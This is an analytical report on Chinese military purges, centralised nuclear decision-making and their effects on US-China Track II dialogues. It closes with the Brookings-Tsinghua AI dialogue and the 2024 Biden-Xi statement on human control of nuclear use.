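The Ukrainian site LB.ua reports that in May China gave two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, death sentences suspended for two years. On 21 September the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) says investigators found they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. Military prosecutors will handle the cases.

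In late October the party's Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had been without a military member since the purge. Zhang also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). The committee's closing statement named nobody to fill the five empty seats on the CMC (ABC Color, 2026, *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi*). The next party congress, in the second half of 2027, is due to renew the party's leading bodies.

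### Did Zhang Youxia leak nuclear secrets?

The day after the January announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that Zhang Youxia was accused of leaking information about China's nuclear weapons to the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 1/27/26* (2026) reproduces the start of the report, by Lingling Wei and Chun Han Wong. People familiar with a closed briefing for senior officers told the reporters that the material included "core technical data". Firstpost adds that, according to the Journal, some of the evidence came from Gu Jun, a former general manager of CNNC. Gu was also under investigation and may have had reasons to cooperate.

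This is fairly good evidence that officers heard the accusation at a briefing, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, calls it "likely specious" in the CSIS collection. He points out that a treason charge is useful to Xi, because no officer can complain about the removal of a traitor. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* calls the claim unsubstantiated and finds that the military newspaper's editorial on the case suggests a political judgement more than espionage. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst quoted by Firstpost, thinks the general had simply become too powerful.

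According to Quillette (2026), Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute doubted that Zhang Youxia could have passed on secrets without many accomplices, because the state monitors a top general's communications and other people attend all his meetings. Thomas also doubted that Zhang would have had access to technical data, which the system keeps in separate compartments. This second point is less convincing, since Zhang had earlier worked in the department responsible for armaments and could have learned a good deal there. Thomas acknowledged that the Journal's sources might be right.

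No public evidence supports the allegation that nuclear data was leaked. Xinhua's list of charges in September did not mention leaked secrets, which counts a little against the allegation, but Beijing would have good reason to hide a real leak. Even if the allegation is false, it may have made Chinese officers and scientists more afraid of talking to Americans about nuclear weapons.

### How outsiders know any of this

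Zhao, who used to work in Beijing, relies on private conversations with Chinese experts as well as on speeches and military publications. The experts can reliably report that they have been excluded from nuclear planning, but they cannot say what happens in meetings they don't attend, and they may overestimate how much influence specialists used to have. Insiders who could correct their account seldom talk to foreigners.

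The speeches have a different weakness, because foreigners know some of Xi's most revealing remarks only from officers or professors who later described them in print, as Sun did. These writers have an interest in showing that they understand the leader's wishes, and their editors decide what the public may read. The published slogans are even harder to interpret. When the Rocket Force began to talk about fighting and winning wars, it may have been expressing a new nuclear doctrine, or it may have been showing loyalty to Xi, who was telling every part of the military to prepare for combat. Zhao thinks it would be premature to conclude that the doctrine has changed.

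Satellite images, the firmest evidence, show where China dug silos and roughly when, but not who chose the number, which alternatives the leaders considered or whether anyone objected.

Personnel notices show that an official has been removed, but the charges in them may be a pretext. Many officers also disappear without a notice. CSIS counted 101 senior officers whom Xi had removed or who had gone missing since 2022, but the authorities had confirmed only 36 of these cases by early 2026. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses the larger figure to calculate that the purge has affected about 52% of the roughly 176 top posts. Counting only confirmed cases, the share would be about 20% at most. The true figure is probably between the two, because officers this senior rarely vanish for innocent reasons.

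### Rival explanations of the purges

Wuthnow compared the careers of the 43 officers on the Defense Department's list with four common explanations.

| Explanation | Xi's supposed aim | How well it fits the careers |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted clean-up | End corruption in one area, such as missile procurement | Fits the first removals, but many later targets had no connection to that area |
| Factional strife | Break up a clique of generals | 18 of the 43 had some link to He Weidong, but most had no career link to him or his main ally |
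| Power consolidation | Remove anyone who might become a threat | Fits Zhang Youxia, but few of the others had notable ties to him |
| Overall readiness | Prepare the whole PLA to fight by 2027 | Fits best, because the removals reached commanders across the services and regions |

Wuthnow's comparison is the most systematic available, and it weakens the popular account of a fight between two factions. The readiness explanation is the hardest to disprove, because almost every senior officer's job affects readiness. The explanations are also compatible. Xi may have started by looking for faulty missiles, discovered how widespread the corruption was, and later come to distrust the general he had relied on to deal with it.

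Tang (2026) argues in *Zhang Youxia’s Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* that General Zhang resisted Xi's plans for developing the military and fell behind Xi's timetable for joint training. Czin, a former CIA analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi’s Military Meltdown* that this was plausible but that the official texts did not prove it. Czin said "we don't actually know" why Xi acted when he did.

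### Rival explanations of the change in nuclear policy

The centralisation began years before the purges, which explain only part of it. Zhao attributes it mainly to Xi's demand for "absolute loyalty". Officials who must guess what Xi wants are safer doing too much than too little, and experts take less risk by praising his policy than by questioning it. Military officers who had long wanted a larger arsenal therefore found Xi receptive to their advice, while civilian specialists lost the access and confidence to argue back.

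Leveringhaus agrees that experts have lost influence but describes a broader politicisation. The party now celebrates the early bomb and satellite programmes to inspire scientists and the public. The arsenal has become a national symbol as well as a military tool, so calling for fewer weapons may sound unpatriotic. Leveringhaus is more cautious than Zhao about the consequences, and warns against assuming that younger, more political experts will favour a larger force or a new doctrine.

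Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) focuses less on any single cause. CNAS's *Assessing China's Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025) sets out three ways to view the subject.

- **The leader.** Xi probably thinks that nuclear weapons bring prestige and are becoming more important, but it is less clear what he thinks they can achieve.
- **Weapons and military organisations.** A larger arsenal gives leaders options they did not have before, and could gradually change what they intend to do. They would have to carry out those options through military organisations that are often corrupt.
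- **Official policy and doctrine.** China gains diplomatically from presenting itself as a restrained nuclear power, so its declared policy will probably stay the same while its forces grow. A war over Taiwan would be the real test of no first use.

The possibility that new weapons create new intentions is a useful correction to accounts that concentrate on Xi, because Chinese policy could then change without anyone having planned it. Stokes recommends that Washington commission an intelligence assessment of how Xi views specific nuclear crises, which suggests that outsiders know little about him even though much now depends on him.

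### How much officials still decide

Zhao describes Xi as having taken personal control of the key decisions, yet he also writes that operational officials have "considerable discretion" over which nuclear weapons to develop and how to plan for their use.

The two claims fit together if Xi sets the direction and leaves the details to the PLA. Chinese leaders usually give general instructions on defence, and an order to build a "powerful" deterrent does not specify how many silos to dig or which targets to aim at. Xi's endorsement protects the PLA from civilian experts who might once have challenged its decisions on such details. On this reading, Xi and the military have both gained power at the expense of everyone else. This would also explain why the build-up seems to lack a single military logic. Some of the new weapons are suited to surviving a first strike, others to a limited nuclear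 exchange in the region, and others seem intended mainly to impress.

Many scholars have assumed a tacit bargain in which the party leaves the PLA some freedom in military affairs and the PLA stays loyal. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Phillip Saunders (2026), a China specialist at the US National Defense University, argues that Xi claimed the right to make every military decision but in practice continued to respect many of the PLA's institutional interests. Saunders thinks the bargain may no longer hold after January 2026.

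The discretion Zhao described in July 2024 may have shrunk since. Officers who have seen their superiors removed may refer more decisions to Xi, or they may push ahead with ambitious plans to prove their loyalty. They also have less reason to report problems. Christensen warns that if Xi removed generals for doubting that the PLA would be ready by 2027, their successors will pass on only good news, which could make Xi overconfident in a crisis.

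Saunders considers four ways Xi might tighten control and doubts that any would solve the problem. Saunders thinks Xi will most likely promote younger generals who may be more honest and obedient, while strengthening political supervision and monitoring.

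## Who can take part from China, what they know and what they can say

A Track II dialogue can influence Chinese nuclear policy only if well-placed people attend, know something about the subject, feel able to discuss it and pass on what they hear to a decision-maker. Xi's centralisation has made all four less likely. The evidence is strongest on what Chinese participants know, and weakest on whether anyone at the top reads their reports.

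### Who attends

From 2009 to 2017, the Beijing rounds of the Track 1.5 series included people from nearly every Chinese organisation that dealt with nuclear weapons. In the volume edited by Roberts, Yao Yunzhu lists officers from the general staff, the armaments department, two military academies and the missile force, as well as diplomats, commerce ministry officials, weapons scientists and academics.

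Santoro and Gromoll recall that the missile force sent nobody to the first few rounds. From the late 2000s its representatives sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers, and serving officers began to attend alongside retired ones.

| Date | Meeting | Who came from China |
|---|---|---|
| From 2004 | Early rounds of the Track 1.5 series | A smaller group, at first with nobody from the missile force |
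| 2009–2017 | Beijing rounds of the same series | Serving and retired officers, including some from the missile force; diplomats and other officials; weapons scientists; academics |
| 2019 | Last Hawaii round | A less senior delegation with no Rocket Force officers |
| March 2024 | Track II meeting in Shanghai | Scholars and analysts, several of them former PLA officers |
| October 2024 | Fail-safe dialogue in Beijing | Current and former officials, and experts |
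| 2025–26 | Nuclear-security dialogue in and near Beijing | Think tanks and technical bodies |

The change is smaller than it looks in the table, which compares different kinds of meetings. Track II meetings exclude serving officers by definition, and Chinese officials could still attend an unofficial meeting, the fail-safe dialogue, in 2024. According to NTI, the weapons academy's strategic research centre also still took part in October 2025, along with the China Institute of Atomic Energy and two think tanks. But Americans no longer have a regular meeting where they can question the officers who operate China's nuclear missiles.

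Chinese academics need permission to meet foreigners. The education ministry has required university approval for overseas trips and collaborations since 2016, and universities extended the rule to foreign organisations' online events in 2020, according to NPR's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences* (2022). Some institutes have gone further, requiring two people to approve a meeting with a foreigner and the expert to submit a detailed report afterwards, and barring anyone from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, complained about these rules in a 2021 proposal to China's top political advisory body, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*.

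The last of these rules would seriously hinder a nuclear dialogue, which depends on the same people meeting for years. A scholar under this rule who attended a series that met twice a year would use up the year's allowance and could not see an American colleague between sessions. Jia did not say how many institutes had the rule, or whether any of them worked on nuclear weapons.

China also bans government employees from business trips abroad for "ordinary research, exchange and study", according to the New York Times' *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*. In some cities, retirees must wait two years to get their passports back. People who handle state secrets need approval and training before they travel, BTW Media's *China revises law on state secrets for data security and restrictions* reports. Rules in force since September 2024 also cover them after they leave their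 posts, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). Track II dialogues rely on retired officials and scientists, so restrictions that continue after retirement could keep away those who know most.

All this shows that the authorities can easily stop an expert from attending, but not how often they do. None of these accounts describes them keeping a nuclear specialist out of a Track II meeting.

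### What they know: the silo fields

The clearest evidence that Chinese experts lack information comes from 2021. Until then, senior experts, including leading military ones, had argued that China's nuclear deterrent was still largely credible. Zhao infers that they expected only modest improvements to the force.

At the end of June 2021, The Washington Post reported that two American researchers, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, had used commercial satellite images to find a field of missile silos under construction. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen then found a second field, and a third was found the same year. The fields are near Yumen, Hami and Jilantai in northern China, and Leveringhaus writes that together they could hold more than 300 intercontinental missiles.

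Many Chinese nuclear experts learned from these foreign reports that their own country was building up its arsenal. The government did not comment at first, and many experts on general security policy dismissed the reports as disinformation. Chinese officials later denied any significant expansion and said they were modernising the arsenal to make it safer and more reliable. Zhao finds this hard to understand, since a larger arsenal is not obviously a safer one. As late as 2024, many of China's nuclear specialists could not explain the military purpose of the build-up when Zhao spoke to them privately.

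If an American had asked these experts in early 2021 whether China was planning a large build-up, they would probably have said no. They might have believed this, and a sincere wrong answer can mislead more than a refusal to answer.

The evidence that Chinese experts did not know about the silos comes mainly from Zhao's conversations. Leveringhaus also writes that several of them did not anticipate the silos, but cites Zhao. Some may have known and thought it safer to pretend otherwise. Either way, Americans could not have learned about the silos by asking them.

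Serving officials may be just as badly informed. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, gives the example of Fu Cong, who headed the foreign ministry's arms control department in 2019. Fu told an international conference that launching on warning would be incompatible with China's promise of no first use, apparently unaware that China was already working towards the ability to do it. He may have known and simply repeated the public position, but Zhao has also found that senior diplomats often do not know of PLA documents that discuss threatening nuclear use to deter certain conventional attacks.

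The State Department's objection to Track II, that knowledge of these issues is highly compartmentalised in China, therefore applies to Chinese diplomats too. Sun Xiaobo, who led the Chinese side in the only official round, held Fu's old post. A foreign ministry delegation can speak for the government without knowing what the Rocket Force is planning.

### What they may say

Chinese participants have sometimes disclosed a good deal. Yao recalls that Hu Side, a leading weapons scientist, gave a "comprehensive and substantive" briefing at the Track 1.5 series on how China was modernising its arsenal. But the Chinese delegation in Shanghai in 2024 discussed no specifics, and the Americans could not know whether the delegates had less to tell or were being more careful.

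Chinese participants have legal reasons to be careful. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers information about major policy decisions, diplomacy and the armed forces if leaking it might harm national security. The Central Military Commission (CMC) defines what counts as a military secret. A civilian scholar might therefore not know whether it is safe to discuss a missile base that foreigners have already written about.

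They also have to guess what will offend the authorities, and people who are unsure of the limits tend to say less than the rules allow. In March 2022, officials kept at least five scholars in China from attending online events at a conference on Asian studies, NPR reports. Police questioned another scholar at home for hours after the scholar presented a paper, partly because they considered the paper's title "incorrect". The paper did not deal with human rights, Tibet, Xinjiang or Hong Kong, the subjects that usually cause trouble.

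Chinese experts are probably safer at a closed dialogue with an approved Chinese host than at a large public conference, because they have permission to be there. Some still speak frankly about the weaknesses of China's arsenal, as they did at the Shanghai meetings of 2024 and 2025. But these remarks support Xi's nuclear build-up, so they carry little risk. Questioning the build-up in front of Americans would be better evidence of candour. Some experts did question it inside China before Xi's position became clear. Zhao finds that Chinese experts now often criticise rival countries' policies in print but rarely examine China's own.

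Leveringhaus expects the problem to get worse and writes that, in the near term, the Chinese experts able to discuss nuclear issues with outsiders could become younger, closer to the party line, more "paranoid" and less well informed about strategy. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) similarly describes Chinese higher education and research as moving closer to the state's security needs.

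This is a forecast, and Leveringhaus stresses that the effects of the changes are not yet known. Younger scholars may be no less interested in arms control. Leveringhaus concludes that foreigners should keep meeting Chinese experts because they will have fewer chances. This is sensible, although meetings with less informed people will produce less information.

### Whether anyone acts on their reports

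Chinese participants write reports, since some institutes require one after every meeting with a foreigner. Tighter control may even have increased their number. It is much harder to find out who reads them. Yao thinks the Track 1.5 series improved the advice that both governments received, but gives no example of advice that Chinese leaders took.

The leadership was ignoring some of this advice well before the purges. For example, it turned down the official nuclear talks that Chinese participants had come to support. Jia warned in 2021 that the restrictions would harm experts' understanding of the world and the advice they give. The South China Morning Post also mentions an argument that China's leaders failed to realise how strong anti-China feeling in Washington was before the trade war.

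The purges have probably made matters worse, because the CMC no longer has an experienced operational commander who could receive a report on nuclear risk. But this is an inference from the CMC's membership, and such reports may reach Xi by other routes.

If Beijing does not respond to a proposal from a dialogue, China's leaders may still have received a report of it. According to Dawn, Bonnie Jenkins, a senior American arms control official, told Congress in May 2024 that China had not responded to the risk-reduction proposals Washington made at the official talks six months earlier. Those proposals went directly to the Chinese government, so China's leaders may have understood them but not wanted them.

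### How centralisation could help

If Xi wanted an agreement on nuclear risk, few people in China could delay it. Zhao writes that Xi's power makes it easier for officials to carry out large changes quickly. Zhao also thinks Chinese leaders are probably deciding the size of the arsenal step by step, without having committed to matching the United States. If so, foreigners may have more influence than many analysts assume.

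Institutes that the leaders trust may also gain influence as other experts lose it. One candidate is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security and took part in the October 2025 nuclear-security dialogue. The ministry has access to the leaders, and in 2020 it reportedly warned that China faced the most hostile international environment since 1989 and had to prepare for a possible armed confrontation with the United States.

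However, that warning matched what Xi already believed. It would take more courage to report that the Americans had made a reasonable argument, or that China's build-up was frightening its neighbours into arming. Xi also demands absolute loyalty, which gives an institute a reason to protect its access by telling him what he wants to hear. Centralisation could therefore speed up an agreement that Xi already favours, but it gives a dialogue fewer ways to change his mind.

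### Why AI experts may speak more freely

Recent discussions of AI seem to have been more open than those on nuclear weapons. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, attended several Track II meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026 and told NPR that they were "very substantive", KPBS reported. According to Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, Chinese participants are saying for the first time that they are behind in some areas but that AI is too important not to discuss.

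AI is likely easier for Chinese participants to discuss than nuclear weapons because many AI experts work at universities and private companies, and much of their research is public. They can discuss how a model produces a false alarm without revealing anything about a Chinese weapon, and both delegations can test the same model. Military AI is also a newer subject than nuclear doctrine, so participants have fewer official positions to contradict.

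This freedom may not last. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The report, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), cites anonymous sources who said the authorities decide who needs approval partly by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Nuclear scientists have faced travel restrictions for years. If Beijing now sees AI engineers as strategic assets too, the best of them may become just as hard to meet.

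AI experts can also speak most freely on the questions that reveal least about nuclear forces. A company researcher may be able to explain how two warning systems could make the same mistake, but is unlikely to know whether China's warning systems rely on the same software. An officer who does know must follow all the restrictions on nuclear secrets.

### Other reasons for weaker participation

Chinese participation in the nuclear dialogues was already declining in 2018 and 2019, so the purges that started in July 2023 cannot have caused the decline.

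Xi's wider centralisation had begun by then, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because serving officers kept attending for years after he took power. Some of the controls are also older than his rule. Six Chinese universities gained the right to approve their own international conferences in 2001 and lost it in 2007.

American policy is a better explanation for the events of 2018 and 2019. The Chinese blamed US sanctions for the postponement of the Beijing round. The sanctions may also have kept the Rocket Force officers away from Hawaii the next year, though Santoro and Gromoll think customs and immigration problems are a more likely reason. The Americans then ended the series. The Chinese had said that the PLA would take part again if the dialogues resumed, but they never resumed, so nobody could test this.

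The pandemic explains much of the gap from 2020 to 2022, because travel stopped and the approval rules for online events made video calls a poor substitute. But it cannot explain why the Chinese participants shared so little when the two sides met in person in 2024. Retirements explain why familiar senior experts no longer take part, but not why their successors would know less.

The dispute over Taiwan is a better explanation for the end of the official talks in 2024 than for the decline of the unofficial ones. American arms sales to the island led to protests throughout the Track 1.5 series, but the meetings usually went ahead without much delay.

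Centralisation is a much stronger explanation for what Chinese participants know. The most likely reason nuclear experts in Beijing had not heard about the silos in northern China is that the people planning the silos did not tell them. Neither American sanctions nor a pandemic would have stopped the experts from hearing about them.

### Limits on the American side

The American delegations have shrunk too. In the best years of the Track 1.5 series, they included senior officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy, as well as former four-star commanders. Only about half a dozen scholars and former officials went to Shanghai in 2024. A Chinese institute could reasonably have concluded that Washington had become less interested.

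Chinese visitors also risk being turned away at the American border. In April 2026, China's foreign ministry said that border officers at Seattle's airport had questioned about 20 Chinese scholars and refused them entry, although they had valid visas for academic conferences (Caixin, *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border*, 2026). Caixin's commentary does not give the scholars' fields, but the case could discourage anyone who has already had to persuade a Chinese university to approve a trip.

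Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with the dialogues, which adds to the problem. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in talks on economics and AI, said that the dialogues need some support from both governments and that he saw "a vacuum" where there should be leadership. These are participants' impressions from before the November 2026 declaration, which promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

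### How organisers can adapt

Organisers can choose questions that Chinese participants can answer without access to secrets. Hypothetical scenarios are the most familiar way to do this. For example, two imaginary countries might both detect a missile launch, which one country's AI system classifies as an attack and the other's as a test. Small mixed groups could then discuss how long each leader should wait, what evidence would change the leader's mind and whom to call, without anyone having to describe a real warning system. However, an expert's sensible answer may be a poor guide to what the Rocket Force would do.

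Public data can help when Chinese participants know less about their own forces than the Americans do. An American might show satellite images of the silo fields and ask how a country with such silos could convince a rival that it did not plan to launch on warning. The Chinese participants would not have to confirm what the images show. Some may still be reluctant to take part, because Zhao reports that the political climate discourages them from exchanging public information.

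Leveringhaus recommends using historical cases from the United States and Europe, which may be less sensitive. The Cold War is useful because it complicates the view, held by many Chinese experts, that relations would be more stable if Washington accepted mutual vulnerability. The Soviet Union did not regard mutual vulnerability as enough, and participants could discuss why without accusing Washington or Beijing.

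Technical work is easier still if both countries want the result. Yao especially remembered an American briefing on how Washington and Moscow verified their arms cuts, a topic that didn't require anyone to reveal Chinese secrets. Zhao proposes that the two governments sponsor joint studies by their experts to clear up misreadings. A joint study would also leave a document officials could use later, even if the participants had moved on.

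Organisers can also invite other countries. Leveringhaus suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers update their glossary of nuclear terms and discuss giving notice of missile launches, building on notifications that China has already made. Chinese participants may find it easier to support a measure that applies to all five than one that looks like a concession to Washington. But a larger group has less time for problems specific to the United States and China, and disputes with Russia could delay its work.

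Organisers can hold meetings in China, as they have for most of the recent nuclear dialogues. Chinese participants then need neither an American visa nor permission to travel abroad, although some institutes still require approval to meet foreigners even in China. Chinese officials can also drop in more easily, which matters if the experts' reports are not reaching them.

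## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the 2024 statement on human control

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security. That same year, the Pentagon decided to stop funding its nuclear dialogue with China. By spring 2024, the Brookings and CISS experts had agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle that November. There is little evidence that the two presidents needed the experts' help to reach their agreement.

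### People, money and rounds

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traces the dialogue to a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. Afterwards, visitors from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutes could hold talks. Xiao described this at a webinar in January 2025, and the transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is the fullest public account of how the meetings work.

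Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that people in both capitals were already talking about an AI arms race while the governments had hardly any way to discuss it. Meserole also hoped that rules for AI would spread as some nuclear rules had, from two leading powers to everyone else.

Fu and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, Biden's former under secretary of defense for policy, later took over the American delegation. Its members have included Melanie Sisson and Ryan Hass, a former official who worked on China. The Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, who also meet among themselves.

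Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the dialogue. The delegations meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, when CISS published a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

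### Memos, scenarios and two glossaries

Before the early rounds, the delegations exchanged written memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how each side expected AI to fail. Americans who believed that Chinese engineers did not understand these failures would expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and the memos made it harder to use that expectation as an excuse to rush American weapons.

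Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios and made sure nobody could tell which country was which, so that the players could think about an accident neither side wanted. The first set included nuclear use, and the two teams proved ready to discuss it. When they later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. The delegations took turns choosing scenarios, and their choices showed which dangers worried each most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

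The dialogue published nothing for its first few years. Shortly before the official AI talks of May 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. The teams had also agreed that humans must be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

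The teams found it harder to agree on vocabulary, so they wrote two glossaries, one American and one Chinese. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared that August and has been expanded twice since. Its unofficial definitions are meant to show what each side means, even where they disagree. For example, it defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. This is close to the narrow Western meaning and leaves out respect for China's core interests.

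The experts also differed over how capable AI will become. Lu told the webinar that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, although Xiao said Chinese experts were divided. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more than who was right, because a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may be willing to let it make strategic decisions.

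In late 2025, members of both delegations published a joint discussion of how to prevent military crises caused by AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, an AI-enabled system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. Sisson asks which of the many possible causes governments should tackle first. The usual method is to multiply each cause's probability by the seriousness of its effects, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers the second option, but would also watch for immature systems that might suddenly come into use.

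This is a useful way to organise a discussion, and it includes a reply from each side. But it leaves the difficult part, agreeing on priorities, to the two governments.

### The dialogue in Thailand

Participants in another series of talks on military AI met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) does not name the organisers. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, took part.

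In one of this group's exercises, an imaginary country's weapon killed another country's pilot because its algorithm was faulty. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. They then drafted standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. The American team met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand and planned to report to them on its return.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

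Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese one, according to the ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

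The talks produced no agreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while China sent foreign policy experts. In statements published afterwards, Washington objected to China's "misuse of AI" and Beijing objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on the technology, SecurityWeek reported. In a Brookings podcast, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which had left the two sides with different ideas of what the talks were for.

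The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) recounts that some observers had hoped the Geneva talks would produce an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command. The delegations were poorly suited to negotiating one. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists neither country's defence ministry among the participating agencies. China's arms control department did not lead its delegation. Brookings had suggested only weeks earlier that the two governments use official talks to discuss military AI, but the makeup of the delegations shows no sign that the Track II dialogue had much influence on the planning.

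Sun is more positive, calling the Geneva talks a cautious but meaningful step. There was no second round under Biden. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima, Peru. They issued no joint document, so the human-control statement consists of matching sentences in each government's own published account of the meeting.

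According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the main Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words except that the leaders "stressed" the need.

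The American account adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese account leaves this out, but a second one, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry's spokesperson published a few hours later, includes a version of it. The second account also uses the verb "affirmed" for human control. The differences are small, and the two governments plainly agreed in advance on the wording about nuclear weapons.

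China had never made such a statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He told reporters the danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and that the statement was a place to start. When asked whether the incoming Trump administration would stand by the statement, he said he had received no assurances, according to the White House transcript *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

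### Did Track II make the statement possible?

Shanahan told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track II, KPBS reported. Kahl was more careful at the Brookings webinar, saying that the experts had agreed on the principle and that the delegation was proud the presidents then endorsed it. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, credited the glossary. He is unlikely to be right, because the experts had agreed on human control months before the glossary came out.

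An anonymous American who took part in the Thailand talks said that officials seldom recommend a complicated subject to their leaders until they are comfortable with it themselves. This participant thought that AI would probably not have been on the agenda at Woodside without Track II. Reports could have reached officials in both countries, because Kahl and Shanahan had held senior posts at the Pentagon and CISS carries out research for China's foreign ministry.

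All these witnesses have an interest in the answer, since they gave their time or money to the dialogues. They may sincerely overestimate their influence, because they saw their own meetings but not the official negotiations. Shanahan also did not say which dialogue had made the agreement possible, so his testimony is weak evidence for the influence of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in particular.

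The wording is more independent evidence. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control. Shanahan (2025) quotes that paper in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

| Text | Key words |
|---|---|
| American, British and French working paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
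| Position of the Brookings and Tsinghua experts, spring 2024 | "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

Like the experts' position, and unlike the 2022 paper, the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. But its wording is ordinary, and American officials were also using the narrower version. Fox News reported that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States had promised that the decision "would only be made by a human being". Dean publicly invited China and Russia to say the same, according to The Japan Times (2024).

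Washington did not need Track II to suggest human control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 paper already described it as "long-standing policy". Before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the two leaders were about to make a pledge covering nuclear warheads, but they did not make one for another year.

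Any effect Track II had must therefore have been in Beijing. The Chinese experts had accepted the principle by spring 2024, but their government did not endorse it in Geneva. That September it declined to support a text from an international meeting on military AI in Seoul. A reporter at Sullivan's briefing described the text as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches. Two months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement. Sullivan would not explain the change and told the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

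The delay shows that agreement among the experts was not enough, though it may still have helped. Advice can take months to move through ministries, and Beijing may have preferred a short sentence agreed with Washington to a longer text written by many countries. The dialogue probably made the idea more familiar to Chinese officials, and may have reassured them that it was not a trap. But Washington had been openly asking for the commitment, and China gave up little by making it, so Beijing might well have agreed without the dialogue.

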